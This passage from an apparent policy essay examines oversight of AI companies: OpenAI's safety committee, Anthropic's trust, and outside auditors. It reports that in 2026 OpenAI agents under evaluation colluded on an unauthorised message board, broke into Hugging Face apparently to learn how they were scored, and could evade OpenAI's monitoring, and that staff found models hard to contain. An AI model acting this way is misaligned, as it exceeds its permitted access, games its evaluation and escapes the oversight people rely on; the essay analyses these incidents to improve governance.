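Both views are consistent with these bodies' silence, so outsiders need to see more of what they do. After each major release, the SSC could publish what it reviewed, whether it asked for changes and whether the company made them. It could leave out details that would help an attacker. A few published cases of managers accepting an unwelcome condition would be better evidence than any description of the committee's powers.

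### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

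The agents were in an internal evaluation, so halting a release would not have prevented the attack. The SSC can also order changes to safety procedures, such as how OpenAI isolates and monitors its agents. But to prevent the attack this way, the committee would have needed to know about weaknesses in the test before the test began.

In October, METR reported that two researchers had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents in July. They found several ways for an agent to escape notice, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The change alone does not show whether OpenAI acted on its own or because a committee insisted.

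The Foundation appointed Christiano about two months after the break-in. He mentioned recent incidents in his statement, but the timing does not prove that the break-in led to his appointment.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A year earlier, the state had accepted the SSC's powers as a reason not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. If the case reaches discovery, the documents OpenAI hands over could show what the committee knew before July and what it demanded afterwards, much as Musk's lawsuit brought out the old board's evidence.

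On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

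Anthropic's point shows that a power over releases alone is not enough. A company could obey a halt and still let thousands of copies of the model write code and run experiments on its own computers, where an escape would start. An oversight body therefore also needs authority over internal use and training. OpenAI's SSC can probably claim some of that authority through its power over safety procedures. The September version of Anthropic's certificate entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but the trustees would have to rely on directors to restrict how the company used that model internally.

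The employees' fears could also make an intervention easier. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had almost no support among the staff. A committee that halted a model in late 2026 might find that many of the people who built it agreed with the decision, and some could supply evidence. The committee should ask them directly, since Axios did not establish how many employees held these views or how many would accept the financial cost of a long delay.

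### What outside auditors could add

Reuters reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House accord of September 2026, voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump.

Auditors could make a board less dependent on the chief executive for information, which was a weakness of OpenAI's old board. An auditor could check whether a model had gone through its safety review, read the results and question the staff who ran the review. OpenAI's directors would not have had to rely on Altman, Murati or Sutskever to find out whether GPT-4 Turbo had been reviewed. A report from someone outside the dispute would also help directors persuade employees and investors.

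Outsiders such as METR can find problems, but companies can keep the evidence from being published. Besides finding the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, METR concluded in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had given METR internal data, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published assessment, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That may justify withholding the details from the public, but not from Anthropic's directors or trustees, who have to decide what to do about the findings.

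If the chief executive hires and pays the auditors and receives their reports first, auditors who want to keep the contract have a reason to soften bad news. The auditors should report to the SSC at OpenAI and to the board's safety committee at Anthropic, with a copy to the trustees, and only those bodies should be able to dismiss them. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, independent directors could receive the reports, but a controlling founder could still overrule them, so a regulator would need to see serious findings too.

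The timetable is another difficulty. The companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.
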